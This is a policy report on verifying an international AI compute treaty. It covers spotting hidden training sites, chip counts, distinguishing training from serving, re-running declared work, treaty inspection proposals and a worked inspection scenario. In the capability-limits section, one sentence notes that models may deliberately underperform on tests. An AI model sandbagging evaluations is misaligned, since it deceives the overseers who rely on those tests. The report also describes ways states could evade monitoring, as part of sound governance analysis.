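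A second sign helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If another screen has the same error rates, 39% of the sites that both screens flag are in fact hidden training sites. A third such screen raises the figure to 92%, but a hidden site has only a 73% chance of being flagged by all three.

Independent signs of a training site are hard to find. Power demand, waste heat and cooling equipment all result from the same electrical load, so a cryptocurrency mine would probably show all three. Counting them as separate evidence would make analysts much too confident. A shipment of AI chips or an employee's testimony is stronger evidence, because a cold store or a steelworks would not normally produce either.

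*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post named after anti-money-laundering (AML) checks, proposes pooling records of imports, building permits, energy, water, hiring and new construction to find connections between them. This is a sensible way to look for independent evidence, but most of the databases the post names are American, and a secretive state would not publish their equivalents.

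Asking the host state for an explanation would clear many innocent sites at lower cost than inspecting them. The owner of a cryptocurrency mine can show what it earns, and the owner of a cold store can show who its customers are. The question would also warn a guilty state, whose operators could delete files within hours. But they could hardly remove the building, its substation and its cooling plant in the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer.

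## What inspectors could establish inside a data centre

Inspectors who got inside a suspected building could probably find out within a day whether it held AI chips that its state should have registered. They would find it much harder to tell whether those chips were training a model or serving one to users. They usually could not prove that a past run had exceeded an agreed limit unless someone had installed monitoring equipment before the run began.

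Suppose again that the example site has 20,000 H100s, and that the agreement limits training runs to 10^26 FLOP and requires states to register every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting the chips

The site's chips would sit in about 2,500 servers, each holding eight. Inspectors could confirm that the site had more than 1,000 chips by checking only 126 of those servers. If it took five minutes to open a server and check what was inside, one person could do this in under 11 hours.

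Scher and Thiergart rated counting chips as highly feasible and thought it could begin within a year if governments wanted it badly enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025) were similarly confident that a host could prove what equipment a building contained. Nuclear arms control has produced methods for checking floor plans, identifying equipment and watching exits.

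A host could put false labels on its chips, and Scher and Thiergart did not expect plain serial numbers to withstand a determined state. A secret digital key inside each chip would be better. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector uses the manufacturer's records to confirm which chip replied. H100s have such a key, but it is unclear whether it would resist a government that could take the chip apart. Identifying individual chips matters most when inspectors want to trace where chips came from, or to confirm that a registered site still holds the ones its state declared. It matters less at an unregistered site, where false serial numbers would not change how many chips inspectors found.

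Inspectors could use power records to check for hidden rooms. If the host shows them a hall with 5,000 H100s, which need about 7 megawatts (MW), and the building's meter reads 28 MW, the host would have to explain the other 21 MW. The comparison is less useful in a building that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

The most likely dispute is over what counts as an AI chip. According to Harack and colleagues, the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as chips built for AI, so a host might fill a hall with them and claim it had nothing to register. An agreement could prevent this if it defined AI chips by performance instead of name.

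### Training a model or serving one

Training and serving a model both consist of simple arithmetic on the same chips. The network between the chips is a clue to which one a site is doing, since a large training run joins thousands of chips with very fast links, while a few dozen to a few hundred can serve a copy of a model efficiently. But a fast network shows only that a site could train a model, and a company might build one in case it wants to train models later. Inspectors could also look at traffic with the outside world. A site with no outside connection is not serving the public, though it might be serving government staff on a closed network.

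Electricity use may also reveal training. Training processes data in batches, so the chips' power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this rhythm for a whole building. In one of its examples, training produces a rhythm of 0.9 cycles a second, which is absent when the chips are serving a model to users. But if the building's electrical system smooths out a narrow band of frequencies around 0.9 cycles a second, the signal disappears and the rest of the power record looks normal.

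Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could disguise training as serving, perhaps by making it 20% slower. That would stretch a 145-day run at the example site to about 174 days, which would hardly deter a government that had already built a secret data centre.

Sensors closer to the chips may be harder to fool. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports recordings of the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 chip as it trained models, served them and did unrelated work. The recordings included training hidden within declared serving, which is probably how an operator would try to cheat.

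Detailed measurements, however, create a security risk. Harack and colleagues warned that 1,000 power readings a second from a single chip can leak the data it is processing, even if the chip encrypts its memory. The H200 recordings are labelled 10 MHz, which is 10,000 times finer. A host could more safely allow a meter that takes a few readings a second for the whole building. Such a meter could pick up a rhythm of 0.9 cycles a second, but a filter can defeat that measurement.

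Inspectors could improve their chances by reading the host's code while the host served a model and recording its power and network use at the same time. If later readings matched this baseline, the inspectors would not need to read the code again. They would have to return whenever the host changed its software, so the method suits registered sites.

Live measurements also show only what the chips are doing at that moment. A host with half a day's warning could stop a training run, load an ordinary chatbot and let inspectors watch it answer questions. Training is becoming harder to distinguish from serving users, because developers increasingly train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers. Generating those attempts involves much the same computation as serving users.

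At a known site, it may be easier to prevent large training runs than to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggested dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger volume of results that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check the cabling and leave cameras to watch it, without seeing the host's code. However, the links might also be too slow for serving images and video, and better methods of decentralised training could make the limit useless.

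### Whether a past run broke the limit

A chip count also sets an upper bound on past computation, which can rule out a violation by a small or new site acting alone. With every chip fully busy in 8-bit arithmetic, the example site would need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If delivery records show convincingly that the chips arrived three weeks ago, the site cannot have broken the limit by itself. A site with 1,000 H100s could not reach the limit by itself in its first 19 months. But if the example site's 20,000 chips have been there for a year, the upper bound is more than 12 times the limit, and the inspectors know only that a violation was possible.

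To learn more, inspectors need records of what the chips did. The host's own logs list which jobs ran on which machines, but a host can forge them. Several researchers have proposed testing such records by re-running parts of the work:

1. During training, the host regularly saves a copy of the model, along with the data, settings and random numbers that it used.
2. The inspectors choose one interval between two saved copies.
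3. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier copy, repeats the host's steps and compares the result with the later one.

If a re-run gives the same results, the host almost certainly did that work as declared. Getting an exact match takes care because chips round numbers, and the order of the sums affects the rounding. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that exact re-runs are possible if the host records the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work and the size of each batch.

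Re-running confirms the work that a host declared, but a cheat would leave the forbidden run out of the records. To rule that out, the host has to account for nearly all its chips' time. In a year, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If inspectors confirm work equal to 40% of that, which is a normal rate of use, the other 60% is still 19 times the limit. The chips probably spent that time waiting for data, but the inspectors would need evidence of it. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, so a run can take more computation than the host declares. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that took 1.5 × 10^25. A cheat could hide other work in that difference.

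Cankaya's design tries to close such gaps by recording everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. Devices called network taps copy the traffic and compute a hash of it, a short string that changes if the data changes. The inspectorate receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the traffic. Later the inspectorate picks hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into isolated computers in its own building, which re-run the work and output a verdict. A host that cannot produce the data fails the check outright, so deleting the records no longer helps.

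Random checks can be surprisingly effective against a large hidden run. To reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, a cheat at a registered site with 100,000 H100s would need about 8% of the chips. If 8% of the work is false, the chance that 40 random checks hit some of it is:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^40 ≈ 96%

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the cheat needs only 0.8% of the chips, and 40 checks would detect the cheating about 27% of the time. The inspectorate would need 400 checks to get back to 96%. These figures assume every check works perfectly and no traffic bypasses the taps.

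None of this helps at a site the inspectorate has only just discovered, because the taps have to be running before the work starts. Cankaya excludes data centres unknown to the inspectorate from the design's scope. At such a site, the only digital records of earlier work available to inspectors are those the host happened to keep and is willing to hand over.

### Which tools are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use. They assumed strong political support and had low confidence in most of the figures.

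| Method | What it could show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | Whether a site should be on the register | Under a year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the site is unsuited to large training runs | Under a year |
| Comparing power and network use with a baseline | That the chips are still doing approved work | Under two years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That a declared run happened as described | One to five years |
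| A secure processor sealed in with each chip | What the chip is computing | Two to five years |

Inspectors could also read all the host's code, which needs no new technology but exposes the most secrets. The quicker methods in the table would be most useful at a newly discovered site.

Cankaya's system is still a working draft. It could use parts already on the market, such as the network taps that stock exchanges and telephone companies use. But nobody has built one important component, a device with its logic fixed in hardware that strips hidden messages out of network traffic. Engineers also have not shown that they can tap the fastest links reliably, or that the whole system would survive an attack by a capable state. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

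### What could vanish before inspectors arrive

A host could destroy digital evidence quickly. Cankaya estimated that overwriting the working memory of a group of servers with random data would take tens of minutes, and overwriting their drives would take hours. That estimate is for overwriting meant to prove to inspectors that the machines are empty, but a host could destroy evidence the same way. It could also cut the power, which empties the working memory almost at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to five days between notice and access, far longer than a host would need.

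| Evidence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Contents of working memory | Until the power goes off or new work replaces them |
| Logs and saved copies of the model | Hours, if the host wants them gone |
| The chips | Days, if the host has lorries ready and nobody is watching the exits |
| Power supply, cooling plant and cabling | Weeks or longer |
| Suppliers' invoices and electricity bills | Years, if the host does not control the companies |
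| What staff remember | Years |

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage over inspectors in a data centre, because uranium particles can last for years and survive a clean-up, as they did at Dair Alzour. Training a model leaves no similar trace in the building. A chip used for a year on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used for a year to serve customers.

The closest equivalent is the finished model. A government would hardly go to the trouble of a secret run and then delete the result, so this evidence probably survives. But the government can keep the few hard drives that hold it anywhere. If inspectors did get hold of a copy, they could use a common rule of thumb:

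training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Inspectors could count a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but the model file need not record how many tokens, or pieces of text, the model was trained on. A model with 500 billion parameters would have taken about 10^25 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, and 10^26 on 33 trillion. Its performance in tests would suggest which figure is more likely, though a developer with better methods could get the same performance from less computation.

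Records outside the host's control may therefore be the best evidence of a past run. The example site would have used at least 97 gigawatt-hours in 145 days, and the power company's bills would show it. Staff may know what the electricity was for. Scher and Thiergart recommended that inspectors interview them in neutral places, with guarantees of their safety. If an agreement gave inspectors access only to the building, they would get neither the bills nor these interviews.

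### What the host would want to keep secret

The most valuable secret is the model's weights (its parameters), because a rival who copied them would get the product of months of computation without having to do it. The host would also want to protect its training code, its customers' data and any military work.

Harack and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that inspectors walking through a data centre and relying on their own senses would learn anything highly sensitive. They would see the layout, the equipment and the connections, which are what they came to inspect. Managed access should therefore work well for a chip count. The host could switch off screens, keep out phones and cameras, and escort the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a host cover its computers, but an AI agreement could not let it cover the chips themselves.

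Checking a past run is different because the evidence is the data that the host wants to protect. Covering part of it could hide the violation, so the host needs a way for a machine to examine the data without a foreign official reading it. Harack and colleagues proposed a neutral data centre that the rival governments would build and guard together. Cankaya would keep the data in the host's own building, on at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectorate and one by a third party. No verdict could leave until all three agreed.

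Both plans depend on security that nobody has achieved. Harack and colleagues wrote that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. A host that refused to put its best model into such a system today would have a legitimate reason, so its refusal would be weaker evidence of cheating than a refusal to let inspectors count chips.

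Armed forces may want to hide even the location of their chips. Harack and colleagues suggested studying data centres built in containers, which inspectors would check before the host moved them to a secret place with the monitoring equipment still attached. This might satisfy an army, but it would make illegal sites harder to find, because a foreign analyst who spotted an unlisted data centre could no longer assume that it was illegal. Harack and colleagues also recommended a simpler precaution, as did Scher and Thiergart, which is to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment. A government planning to cheat would have good reason to ignore this advice, since having such equipment nearby would give it an excuse to keep inspectors out.

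### How much dual use matters

Dual use makes past runs hard to judge, as sceptics rightly argue. A permitted run and a forbidden one use the same chips, software and staff, and may differ only in how long they last. A forbidden run leaves no equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, which is suspicious in itself, because the run's last operation looks just like its first.

A duty to register data centres avoids most of this problem, because an unlisted site is a violation whatever its chips are doing, and inspectors only have to count the chips. The IAEA's safeguards work similarly. A state must declare its peaceful nuclear material, and hiding it is a breach whether or not the state wants a bomb.

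But registration makes the violation easier to prove partly by making it less serious. AI chips are common in ordinary business, so if the registration threshold were low, honest governments would sometimes miss a site. A government that hid a site could then claim to have overlooked it, as the host of an unannounced military exercise could under the Vienna Document, and other governments might be reluctant to punish it. That excuse is believable for a site with 1,500 chips, but much less so for one with 20,000 and its own substation. Even if nobody punished the state, the inspectorate could start monitoring the chips, which would stop the site from being used in secret again.

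### If the agreement limits abilities

A compute limit only indirectly restricts the abilities that worry governments, and it becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take little more than 10^25 FLOP in two years. An agreement could instead forbid models with certain abilities, such as giving expert help with biological weapons.

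Inspectors would then have to test the model. They would need to know that the host had given them the right one. They could check this by comparing its hash with that of the model in use, if they trusted the computer that made the comparison. A developer could also train a model to do badly in tests, or the model might do so even without such training. Some abilities might appear only after further training. Harack and colleagues pointed out that it is easy to demonstrate an ability but hard to demonstrate the lack of one. A test could therefore prove a violation more convincingly than it could prove compliance.

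Delays in inspection would matter less under such a rule. A forbidden model stays forbidden for as long as a copy exists, so inspectors who arrived months after training ended could still find the owner in possession of it. But if they found nothing, a copy could still be on a drive in another city. Counting chips would remain useful, because running the model for many users would take a lot of them.

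Cankaya had rules of this kind in mind and considered total FLOP too coarse a measure to enforce them. The network taps would let inspectors check a sample of a site's work to see whether the model behind it was on an approved list. Software could make the comparison, but somebody would still have to decide which models to list.

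## Proposals for inspecting suspected AI sites

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. A group at Uppsala University in Sweden proposes that unusual data trigger inspections, so that no government has to accuse another. Two other proposals borrow from the IAEA and would pressure governments through their supply of AI chips. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

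### A draft treaty with a 24-hour deadline

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They want governments to halt work on AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction.

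The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. These limits are very low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have broken the ban.

States would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. Scher and colleagues chose this number because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, even in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. Clusters this small would be hard to find. In an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues expect them to stay off the register until the second year, and rate satellite images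 as very useful only for sites with 10,000 chips or more.

An inspection on suspicion would work like this:

1. A party, or the agreement's own analysts, brings "credible information" about dangerous AI activities to an Executive Council.
2. The Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides by consensus whether to inspect.
3. The host must give access within 24 hours of that decision. In the meantime, officials from a party to the agreement may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.
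4. A team that both the requesting and the inspected party have approved examines the site, and passes on to the Council only what bears on the agreement.

No party would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. A worried government could also ask for an explanation first, and the other side would have to give one within five days.

On paper this is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a host can delay access for five days. The exit checks are also stricter, since chemical inspectors may not search people. But the Council has no deadline for its decision. With a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, the site of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example could complete a banned run in about 35 hours, so inspectors would probably arrive too late to see it, though they would still find the unregistered chips.

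### A veto for the two main parties

Scher and colleagues modelled this clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. An inspection would need the consent of every Council member, whereas under the Convention it goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. China and the United States, the two states with the most advanced AI industries, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. Every other country would have to admit inspectors if those two agreed.

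Taking away the inspected party's vote would not easily solve the problem, because the other member of a two-member council would then decide alone. That would come close to the Tlatelolco right of 1967, and Washington and Beijing might find it as hard to accept as Argentina and Brazil did. If the council had several more members and decided by majority, neither party could block an inspection or order one alone. The draft allows the Council to grow, but gives each new member a veto too.

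The inspection clause does not specify what happens if a host refuses entry. The Council could find that the state had broken the agreement, then require more monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. A Council member could veto such a finding against itself. Any party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could still act alone. It would be expected to start with measures such as trade restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

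Scher and colleagues included the threat of force to deter cheating, but combined with the veto, that threat could be dangerous. If China blocked an inspection, a frightened American government could impose sanctions or use force, but it would have no agreed way to establish the facts. China would be in the same position if the United States blocked an inspection. It also seems unlikely that a nuclear-armed state would keep a promise not to retaliate for a strike on its own territory.

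### Inspections without an accuser

The Uppsala proposal starts from the record of past treaties. In April 2026 the university's Alva Myrdal Centre brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students for a two-day research sprint. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They reported three patterns:

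- In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms rely on the parties' own inspectors. International organisations supply the inspectors in 47.4% of the mechanisms in wider treaties, but in only 4.9% of those in two-party treaties.
- All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from two-party treaties.
- International inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom the parties send themselves.

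These figures describe what negotiators wrote, not how well it worked. The sample is also small, since the percentages would fit 18 of 38 mechanisms in wider treaties and 3 of 61 in two-party ones. More than half of the mechanisms in wider treaties have no international inspectorate, as in the Vienna Document. The count of clauses on national technical means may be incomplete, because Scher and colleagues point to similar wording in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is open to every state. Their draft forbids interference and concealment, so disguising a data centre would be a violation even before inspectors entered it.

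From these patterns, Andersson Sundén and colleagues concluded that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own new inspectorate. They do not want to follow Tlatelolco's members, who gave the work to the IAEA in 1992. Their inspectorate would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports, cloud computing use and data that companies volunteer. It would inspect the largest sites routinely, and others when a state asked or the data looked wrong.

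The most original part of the proposal is the automatic trigger. A sufficiently odd reading would start a challenge inspection without a request from any government. The stated reason is that governments do not request such inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron, so an agreement should not depend on anyone's willingness to accuse.

Syria partly fits that explanation. Russia protected Assad's government, though it alone could not have blocked a chemical weapons inspection. An automatic trigger would have spared other governments from having to accuse Syria, but Russia could still have exploited an inspection that found nothing. The Vienna Document addresses the same reluctance differently, by letting governments request inspections without giving a reason.

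Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be and what access inspectors would have. They also warn about staffing. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap matters more for judging what a site has trained than for counting chips, which a competent technician could do.

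### Agencies modelled on the IAEA

Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which appeared online in 2025. National regulators would require reports on how data centres use their chips, and could in time send inspectors to check the reports and look for tampering. The international agency would begin trial audits and inspections of data centres only in the last of five phases, after joint testing of models and agreement on safeguards.

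Belfield's plan would penalize uncooperative states by barring any country without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips. A few exporting countries could stop chip sales themselves, whereas North Korea's refusal in 1993 went to a divided Security Council. Belfield noted that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

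That penalty would work best against countries that buy all their chips abroad. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China makes some of its own and already faces American export controls, so the threat of a cut-off is weaker there. An offer to relax the controls in return for inspections might be more persuasive, but American officials have kept export controls out of the current talks.

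*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop large training runs. The paper compares the system to income tax, where governments withhold some tax from wages and audit the accounts later. Similarly, licences and limits built into chips would prevent most violations, and inspections would look for the rest. Regulators could seize illegal chips or fine the data centre. Older chips would lack the built-in limits.

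### The designs side by side

The table compares the two proposals most concerned with inspection on suspicion with the chemical treaty.

| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an inspection? | Any party | Any party, or the agreement's own analysts | Any party, or an automatic trigger |
| What evidence do they need? | All appropriate information behind the suspicion | "Credible information" | An anomaly in the data, or a party's request |
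| Who decides? | It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes against it | The Council by consensus, so the US and China each have a veto | Nobody, if the trigger is automatic |
| How soon do inspectors get in? | Up to five days after notice | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Open |
| What can they see? | As much as managed access allows | No detailed rules; only relevant findings go to the Council | Open |
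| What follows a refusal? | The Council can recommend measures, including suspension of rights | No specific rule; possible sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Open |

Tlatelolco has had little visible influence on this work. The Uppsala essay does not mention it. For their inspection clause, Scher and colleagues cite the chemical treaty, two US–Soviet missile treaties and the IAEA's request to North Korea. Belfield takes the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add the chemical treaty and an export control arrangement. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the nuclear and chemical treaties. This is a pity, because Tlatelolco's history shows what happens when negotiators replace a guaranteed inspection with one that needs a council's permission.

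### Would either power let inspectors in?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the two governments should exchange technical advice instead of negotiating anything like an arms control deal, and should keep access to American models off the agenda. Official talks have so far stayed close to that approach.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants an agreement because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that the Chinese side did not.

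If Dodge and Hochberg are right, an agreement that relied on each government to police its own companies would be a bad deal for the United States. But their argument also supports using foreign inspectors, who could find violations that Chinese courts would ignore. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, not trust. The MIRI draft does not fully resolve Dodge and Hochberg's concern, because a Chinese government that planned to cheat could use its veto.

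AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues the opposite, that inspectors could begin work with existing methods if leaders wanted them to. Under its plan for "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would have broad access to the leading AI companies, including their internal messages and work logs. They could read what staff wrote about the computing done in a hall of chips instead of having to infer it. They might also find signs of a secret site elsewhere, such as a team of researchers disappearing from a company's records.

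There is some precedent for rivals accepting inspectors. The United States and China have both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges them to accept challenge inspections. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams monitored what left the gates but did not enter the factories.

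*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites as another precedent the IAEA inspectors who already work alongside Chinese regulators in China's civil nuclear industry. Their presence shows that China can host foreign inspectors, but it is weak evidence that China would accept inspections on suspicion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige China, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, to accept safeguards, and China chooses which plants to offer.

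Governments that accept inspections in principle can still fail to agree on how many to allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. An AI agreement could make a similar compromise by covering only large sites at first.

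The doubts about access are most convincing for Whole-Lab Inspection, which would expose a company's most valuable secrets to a rival state. They are less convincing when inspectors only want to count chips in a building that should have been registered. Governments could accept a right to count chips and still refuse Whole-Lab Inspection.

### What Chinese authors propose

Chinese statements favour international rules, but the ones available in English do not call for foreign inspectors. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a speech in which Xi Jinping called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and for technological monitoring and early warning. Monitoring could include inspections, but a framework that needs consensus would probably give China a veto over them. A veto would fit China's position that challenge inspections under the Chemical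 Weapons Convention are a last resort.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong prefers technical evidence. Developers would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. They could then use cryptography to prove to outsiders that something had happened without revealing the model's weights or data. This would address the secrecy concerns of both Chinese and American companies.

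American, Chinese and European researchers have also begun to work on the subject together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how governments could turn broad aims into specific claims that another state can check. Its abstract groups the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections on suspicion would fit most naturally under oversight, and Dong's cryptographic records under proof.

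Shih and colleagues describe their paper as support for dialogue and say arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing. Their abstract proposes no right of inspection and names no treaty as a model. The paper is still evidence that researchers from both countries can discuss verification in some detail, though they cannot commit their governments.

### Could inspectors be spies?

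An inspector who learns how a company trains its best model could save a rival months of work. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up, though it accepts as partly true the argument that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about American inspectors.

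A proposal in Lawfare would have a computer check secret data and reveal only the result. Such methods cannot find undeclared computers, so they cannot replace entering a suspected building.

Under the MIRI draft, sensitive registered sites could have more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could still leak secrets, and their clause on suspected sites has no detailed rules on what a host may cover during an inspection.

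### False alarms and automatic triggers

A government could also request inspections to disrupt a rival's companies. The MIRI draft limits this with its cap of 20 a year and its consensus requirement, but sets no penalty for a malicious request. The veto would stop harassment of the United States or China, but it would also stop justified inspections.

Automatic triggers would remove the malicious accuser but not the mistakes. In the earlier example, a screen of 1,000 large power users flagged about 52 sites, of which fewer than two were hidden training sites. If every flag led to an inspection, 20 visits a year would take more than two and a half years. For half of the inspections to find a hidden site, the false-alarm rate would have to be:

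1.8 hidden sites flagged ÷ 998 innocent sites ≈ 0.18%

That is far below the 5% in the example, so a trigger would have to combine several independent signs.

If the threshold for an alarm were public, a cheating government could also stay below it by building its own power station or dividing the chips among several buildings. Keeping the threshold secret would make evasion harder, but it would also make it harder for an innocent government to check that an alarm was genuine. Much of the data would come from the suspected state or its companies, which could withhold or falsify it. A rival could try to provoke an inspection by ordering chips through a front company in the target country.

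Even with an automatic trigger, the host can refuse to admit inspectors. The other governments must then decide what to do, which brings back the politics that the trigger was supposed to avoid. Officials who run the monitoring system might also make it less sensitive to avoid a confrontation, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a decision not to request an inspection.

A safer first step would be to request an explanation automatically after any odd reading. The state would have to explain the building within five days, the period in the MIRI draft, and an inspection would follow unless the explanation could be checked from outside. A few random inspections of sites that had set off no alarm would also make it riskier to cheat by staying below the threshold.

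## One suspected site taken through each set of rules

These rules would treat the same suspicion differently. In an invented case, states A and B belong to an AI agreement that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and requires members to register every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. A's satellites have photographed a building in B with its own substation and enough cooling plant for about 28 megawatts (MW). Shipping records show that a nearby trading company received 2,500 servers containing 20,000 H100s. The building is not on the register.

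A does not know that B started a training run there 100 days ago. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run has used about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP and will pass the limit in another 45 days. When A makes its request on day 0, B has broken its duty to register the site but not yet the limit on training.

Suppose the agreement's inspection procedure, including its deadlines, had been copied from one of five models. In the 1992 Tlatelolco version, an AI inspectorate takes the IAEA's place. The table assumes B hears of the request on day 0.

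| Model | Who can stop the inspection | When inspectors could enter the building |
|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco 1967 | Nobody, on paper | No deadline, only "immediately" |
| Tlatelolco 1992 | The Council, the inspectorate or B | No deadline |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Three-quarters of the Council, within 12 hours | Day 1 if B cooperates, day 5 at the latest |
| Vienna Document | B, if it has filled its yearly quota | Day 2 if B agrees; otherwise they see only the surrounding area |
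| Automatic trigger | Nobody, once the data cross the threshold | No deadline |

### The request under each model

The 1967 text covers a violation that "is about to be carried out", so A could ask for an inspection before the run passed the limit. A would write to the General Secretary with its reasons, and the Council would have to arrange the inspection at once. Article 10 of the *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1967) requires a Council able "to function continuously", so A should not have to wait for a scheduled meeting. But a Council without inspectors, like OPANAL's, would probably still be looking for some on day 45. The text does not provide for watching the exits in the meantime, so B could remove the chips.

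If B refused entry, the General Conference could declare that B was not complying. Such a declaration needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, so B and its supporters could block it with just over a third of the votes. A could take B to the International Court of Justice only with B's consent. The refusal would be hard to interpret, because the text doesn't provide for managed access and an innocent B might refuse entry just to protect a company's secrets.

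Under the 1992 rules, A would report an extraordinary circumstance, and the Council would decide whether to ask B about it. B would have to answer promptly, but the rules set no deadline. The Council could then ask the inspectorate to consider an inspection, and the inspectorate would have to consult B. If the Council's next regular meeting were two months away and nobody called a special one, the run would finish about two weeks before the Council first discussed it.

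Even if the Council acted faster, the inspectorate would still need B's agreement. In North Korea's case, the IAEA's Board took 16 days to call access urgent, and the inspectors never got in. After B had weeks of warning, A might have only the building, its power supply and other companies' records as evidence. B might not have to refuse an inspection, because it could win the vote in the Council or draw out the consultations. Other governments would then have no refusal to judge.

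Of the rules compared here, only the Chemical Weapons Convention's set a deadline for entering the building. A would send its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, who would give B at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors landed. By day 5 the run would have stopped, and B could have deleted its logs and its saved copies of the model. The chips would be harder to hide. The registration threshold is 1,000 chips, or 125 servers, so B would have to remove at least 2,375 of its 2,500 servers to get down to it.

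B may have up to 24 hours before it must start recording the vehicles that leave. To clear the building in that time, it would have to load about 99 servers an hour. A large crew with lorries waiting might manage it, but A could be photographing the site throughout.

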